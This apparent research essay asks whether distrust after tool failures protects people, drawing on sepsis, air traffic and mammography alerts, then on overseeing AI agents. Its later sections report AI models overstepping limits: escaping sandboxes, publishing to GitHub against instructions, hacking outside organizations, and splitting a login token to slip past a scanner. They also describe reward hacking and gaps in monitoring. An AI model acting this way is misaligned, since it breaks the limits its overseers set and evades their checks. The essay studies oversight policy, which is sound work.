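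There are two reasons to be careful with this ranking. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with AgileMD, the company that makes eCART, so the company had an interest in eCART ranking above its competitors. The researchers also calculated eCART and NEWS afterward from the records, whereas staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time. If staff acted on one of those visible scores and prevented a patient from deteriorating, the useful warning would count as a false alarm. This second problem is less worrying because the results were consistent between campuses that sent mobile alerts to nurses and those that didn't.

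Edelson and colleagues cite studies from the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University in which the Epic index instead appeared to beat NEWS. The Michigan and Vanderbilt researchers defined deterioration differently, and at Vanderbilt they counted calls to the rapid response team, which staff may have made because the Epic score was high.

At least one of these products has improved. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, version 5 of eCART had an AUROC of 0.834 across almost 1.8 million hospital stays, compared with 0.775 for version 2 and 0.766 for NEWS. These figures are lower than Yale's partly because the results depend on which scores researchers count. A nurse who saw little reason to prefer version 2 to a simple score would have been about right, but she should reconsider if her hospital installs version 5.

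The Yale comparison doesn't cover how staff responded to the scores, so it can't show whether anyone stopped using one or went back to it. But Edelson and colleagues cite a multicenter study that associated an earlier version of eCART with lower mortality among high-risk patients, which suggests that ignoring a good score can harm patients. Even the Epic index may help when staff have a plan for using it. In a small study at Stanford, patients whose scores crossed the alert threshold appeared less likely to need emergency escalation than those whose scores didn't, perhaps because the alert had prompted earlier care.

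### False alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers use software that raises a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Experiments had suggested that false alerts would cause alert fatigue, which researchers call a "cry-wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for this effect in live operations in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, noting whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller responded and whether the aircraft came too close together.

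Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there were no more likely to come too close to each other. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This early action makes the result harder to interpret, because if a controller has already turned an aircraft away, we can't tell from her response whether she would have believed the alert. Controllers who distrusted the software and worked entirely from the radar display could have produced the same tracks as controllers who trusted it. The study is better evidence that false alerts did little harm than that controllers still trusted the alerts. With only five facilities, it could also have missed a modest effect.

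These alerts were also much better than most sepsis alerts, because more than half of them were true. Other researchers have found higher rates of useless alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated, partly from how often and when controllers responded, that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the facilities that handle aircraft en route. But a controller may also fail to respond because she has already dealt with the problem or has stopped paying attention, so these rates don't directly measure false alerts.

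In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007), the same team, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, had already recommended changes to the alert software and its displays, which they expected to make controllers more effective. Wickens and colleagues compared facilities with different false-alert rates rather than one facility before and after such a change, so their study can't show whether controllers' opinions of the alerts would eventually improve if the alerts did.

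A much worse system was in use in West African airspace. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false, partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors. A controller there had good reason to doubt any particular alert. But the paper also points out that if conflict alerts sound the same as other warnings, controllers may start to ignore those warnings too.

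Controllers would quickly notice a repair to this system because the false alerts, about one a day, would stop. An improvement to a sepsis model is harder to notice because the better model may still raise mostly false alarms. But a week without alerts wouldn't prove that the repaired system could detect a real conflict. With only two true alerts in 11 months, controllers would need tests or simulations to find out.

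### Where distrust does little harm

None of these cases includes measured harm from distrust that outlasted a tool's faults. They suggest when such harm is likely, but the comparison is rough because the tools and their users differ in many other ways.

Distrust does the least harm when people can do the job well without the tool. Controllers had their own view of the traffic, nurses at Yale could calculate NEWS, and CAD's users read images at least as accurately without the software. But an alternative that was good enough to justify rejecting an old tool may be worse than the tool that replaces it. Using NEWS instead of the Epic index was sensible, but using it instead of eCART would cause many more false alarms while detecting almost the same number of cases.

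Distrust also does less harm when an alert is quick to check, because a wary person can look before deciding whether to believe it. A controller can glance at two aircraft already on her screen, and a radiologist can look again at a marked spot. But a nurse has to leave another patient to answer a deterioration alert, so she has more reason to rely on her general opinion of the alerts, which may be out of date.

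People can correct an outdated opinion only if they see what happens afterward. A controller usually finds out within minutes whether two aircraft are getting too close, but an interval cancer may not appear for up to two years. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, MASAI's rates imply about nine interval cancers after standard reading and about eight after AI-supported reading. Even if that difference is real, she would never notice it from her own cases, so she has to rely on trials and cancer registries to learn whether the software has improved.

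## What does each answer imply for overseeing more capable AI?

If lasting distrust protects people, an organization should keep the restrictions it imposes after an AI fails until it has strong evidence that it can lift them. If lasting distrust mostly causes disuse, the organization should let restrictions expire or test whether they are still needed with each new version. Testing each version works well for common errors but can easily miss a rare and dangerous fault. Having people approve every action doesn't solve this problem, because people in one large experiment refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

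The choice matters most for AI agents, which run code, change files or send messages, because nobody can review everything that thousands of agents do. A radiologist, by contrast, could read a mammogram without software.

### Two policies

Suppose a company's coding agent deletes a customer database, and the company then requires an engineer to approve every command. Under a standing restriction, she keeps approving commands until someone shows that the agent is safe without her. Under an expiring restriction, the company tests the next version and drops the requirement if that version passes.

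The policies differ mainly in who must produce evidence. Anyone who wants to lift a standing restriction must show that doing so is safe, while anyone who wants to extend an expiring one must show that it is still needed. When evidence is plentiful, both policies lead to the same decision, so the choice matters most for failures too rare to show up in a test.

A standing restriction doesn't keep the engineer wary, either. The company can keep the approval step for years while she comes to trust the agent completely and approves every command without reading it.

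### Why a rare failure favors keeping restrictions

A fault that appears in one task in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of going undetected in a test of 1,000 tasks. If the developer tests ten releases this way without fixing the fault, there is a 37% chance that all ten will pass. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

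Real incidents can be rarer than that. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations. If each break-in took one run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and Anthropic would need about 141,000 runs without a break-in to rule out a rate that high in a new version. The comparison is rough because Claude could reach those organizations only when someone had left internet access open by mistake.

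A clean record also shows only that nobody has noticed a failure. In a September 2026 letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest of these break-ins happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's record would therefore have looked clean in June. Anthropic started its review two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A clean record is even weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because its good behavior in tests may not carry over to real use.

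New versions aren't always safer, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI behavior that conflicts with what its developers want) from "very low" to "low". The increase may partly reflect what the company had learned about its models. Even so, a policy of lifting restrictions automatically with each new version would have lifted them while the developer's own risk estimate was rising.

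### Why fast replacement favors retesting

Developers now replace models so quickly that a slow test may never finish. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If each version had to complete its own three months of use without failures, versions replaced every two months would never qualify. If the record carried over instead, overseers would be judging the current version by the record of one no longer in use.

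Distrust can also keep overseers from using tools they need. Reviewing a million agent actions at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 40 people. If reviewers refuse to use AI monitors because an early one was poor, they will leave most of those actions unreviewed.

Even someone who reads each action may miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to use a login token to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked the token, the model split it into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions.

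*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case of people dismissing correct warnings from a safety tool. AI companies train models partly in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. Some of these environments have flaws that let a model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic says its automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

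Those dismissals were disuse if checking the warnings properly would have been worth the effort. But we don't know how many warnings were false, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were too skeptical in general. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss and trying to make them more precise. Greater precision is the better remedy for fatigue because it raises the share of checks that find something, while stricter rules for dismissal only add work to each false warning.

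Retesting can work for a rare failure if the developer already knows what provokes it. Suppose a fault appears in one in 10,000 ordinary tasks but in one in 20 tasks designed to provoke it. About 60 clean results on the designed tasks would rule out a one-in-20 rate. Anthropic has added a test of this kind, a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

These tests cover only failures that someone has thought of. Writing in September about the July break-ins, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In an August study of how AI can help fix alignment failures, Anthropic also noted that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure. Passing a test for last year's failure therefore justifies lifting a new version's restrictions aimed at that failure, but not necessarily its other restrictions.

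### A good monitor whose alerts are mostly false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are true, which gives a PPV of about 1%. Reviewers have to check about 102 alerts to find one harmful action.

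That PPV is far below the 12% of the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan because harmful actions are so rare, but the monitor is a much better tool. A flagged action is 98 times as likely to be harmful as the average action, while a patient flagged by the Epic model was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient. A reviewer who judges the monitor by its false alarms could easily distrust it as much as a nurse distrusted the Epic model, with much less reason.

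She would be strongly tempted to stop reading the alerts. If she checked 50 a day, she would find nothing harmful on about 61% of days. She would be right 99% of the time if she dismissed every alert unread, and she might not hear about the harmful ones until weeks later, if at all.

Under the C/B rule, checking is worthwhile if stopping a harmful action is worth more than 102 checks, which take eight and a half hours at five minutes each. Saving a company's production database is easily worth that much work, unlike saving a temporary file. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the harmful actions she reads, the work per action stopped doubles to 17 hours.

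The company can reduce the burden by having people check alerts about irreversible actions first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by AI agents and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If every action were equally likely to trigger a false alert, about 80 of the 9,999 false alerts in the table would concern irreversible actions. The real number would probably be higher, because a well-designed monitor would flag such actions more readily. Sorting alerts this way could also miss harm that builds up through steps that each look minor, such as splitting a login token.

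A more precise monitor would help even more. If a new version wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 1%, its PPV would rise to 9%, and reviewers would find one harmful action in every 11 checks. A reviewer who had found one every two days would find four or five a day. She would notice this improvement much faster than a nurse would notice a better sepsis model. A version that caught all 100 harmful actions but raised as many false alarms as the old one would look the same to her.

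### Asking people to approve every action

Many companies try to prevent harmful actions by having a person approve each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its proposed plans.

The 97% doesn't prove that users were careless. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer checking only for harm would approve 99.99%. An experiment in the same article is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

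Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) to block dangerous actions without asking the user. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

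Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands it missed. A company that kept human approval as a backup would have gained little protection despite many interruptions.

This result warrants caution because Anthropic ran the comparison to justify a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result can't show how well auto mode tells dangerous commands from safe ones. Willison (2026), a software developer, agreed that constant requests for approval wear people down, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation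 of Anthropic's claim that auto mode protects agents from malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a serious problem for standing restrictions that depend on human approval. Suppose each approval takes ten seconds and one action in 10,000 is harmful. Reviewers would spend about 200 hours for each harmful action they stopped at the experiment's average rate, and about 560 at the rate after 50 requests. With the monitor in the table, they would spend eight and a half hours if they recognized every harmful action they reviewed, and about 63 if they recognized only 13.6% of them.

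People also find ways around a check that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. If a company keeps a tiresome restriction long after a failure, its staff may end up less protected than they would have been under a lighter one.

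### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, shows that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they use it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

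Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, their approach is close to protective skepticism. But people who approve each step can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. People also didn't always interrupt because of an error. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

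The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. That could be too little supervision or too much, depending on how many of those steps contained errors. Users were also less involved in harder tasks, even though there was more to check. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

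The study doesn't show how people respond to a failure. The most experienced group, like the daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed, excludes anyone who gave up after a bad failure. To learn whether failures make people better supervisors, Anthropic would have to follow the same users before and after a failure and record whether they interrupted harmful actions or harmless ones.

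Anthropic later announced that from August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start in auto mode by default. In October, it said it would extend auto mode to most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, since errors there would do the most damage.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

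Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (automation bias). They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

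Article 14 doesn't mention disuse. A hospital whose sepsis tool counted as high-risk could satisfy these requirements even if its nurses ignored every useful alert. But the article also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's "capacities and limitations" and interpret its output correctly. A hospital that took this seriously would tell nurses when a new version was better, which could make them more willing to use it.

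Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much on its own. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, telling people to be skeptical barely changed which suggestions they accepted, and Anthropic's testers became less vigilant as requests accumulated. The requirement that overseers be able to monitor a system and detect anomalies is more promising, if they have enough time and a way to check the output.

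One part of Article 14 works like a standing restriction. When an AI system identifies a person from biometric data, such as a face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This rule applies however accurate the software is, although governments can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second check helps less if both people tend to accept whatever the system suggests.

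Companies have time to prepare for the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic returned to work after failures

OpenAI's experience with its long-horizon model, which can work unattended for long periods, shows how a developer can lift a restriction in stages. During internal use, OpenAI told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, its internal chat service, but the experiment came with instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub.

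OpenAI suspended internal access to the model after incidents like this one. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built the monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access under monitoring and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

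This was a good way to test whether OpenAI had fixed the known failures, but the replays covered a small set of situations that OpenAI already knew about, and several weeks of limited use can't rule out a rare failure. One of the supposedly low-severity actions was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no harm because it timed out before it ran. It makes sense to count the action as minor when measuring damage, but less sense when predicting what the model might do next time.

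OpenAI made its first safeguards deliberately conservative, then adjusted them to interrupt people less often. Starting with strict safeguards makes sense when the cause of a failure isn't yet clear, because reviewers need the most protection then. The company can then reduce false alarms before people learn to ignore them. This approach works only if somebody keeps measuring what the looser safeguards miss.

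On July 21, a day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models had escaped a test environment and also hacked four other services. A good record in monitored internal use was little protection against a failure in a different setting.

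This time OpenAI restricted training as well as use. In August, it said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It resumed smaller runs but held back its largest planned run until it could "establish more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Resuming small runs first was a sensible compromise between the two policies, because OpenAI could collect evidence about its repairs while risking less.

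Anthropic also lifted its restrictions in stages. After Claude's break-ins, the company paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and briefly paused its own tests. It resumed them after adding a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen and setting rules for the outside testers. It also paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, and by August 31 most RL training had resumed. Some environments stayed off until a person could review them, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

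An earlier freeze at Anthropic came closer to a standing restriction. For about a month from April, the company stopped all changes to the RL environments it used to train its products. It found problems in more than 10% of them, and each of those had to be fixed and pass a new review before Anthropic could use it in another training run. This approach is practical for training environments because reviewers can inspect them one at a time, but a model's future behavior is much harder to inspect.

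In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It was the company's second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A week later it also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

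### What has happened since October

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the September pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired them. OpenAI said the exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route may still exist.

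The exercise mainly tested how well OpenAI could contain its models, so it provides little evidence that the models had become less inclined to escape. It can still justify resuming work, since an agent that can't get out does less damage. But the remaining restrictions then matter more, because the company is relying on them rather than on the models' good behavior.

Outside checks of OpenAI's systems were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organizations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

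Independent verification matters because a developer bears the losses from a pause, while outsiders bear much of the risk of ending it too soon. In its August account of the changes, OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Hugging Face had no say in when OpenAI's models were safe to test. A company will tend to check too little when much of the benefit of checking goes to others.

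OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, after holding back its predecessor. Because it judged each version separately, OpenAI could reject one model without giving up on the next. But Exame also relays an Axios report in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said some unreleased models were more capable than any released one and harder to control. It would be especially risky to let a restriction on those models lapse because the version had changed.

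On November 30, Anthropic went further, though it said no incident had prompted the decision. It paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue.

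Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. An expiring restriction becomes weaker when a new version arrives, but this one restarts with each new model. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Whether two weeks is enough depends on how closely people watch the model. The April break-in went unnoticed for about three months, so the wait will help only if Anthropic's newer monitors find problems much faster.

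Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Retesting would then be compulsory, but restrictions would not lapse automatically. He also proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organizations, so developers would not decide alone whether their models had passed.
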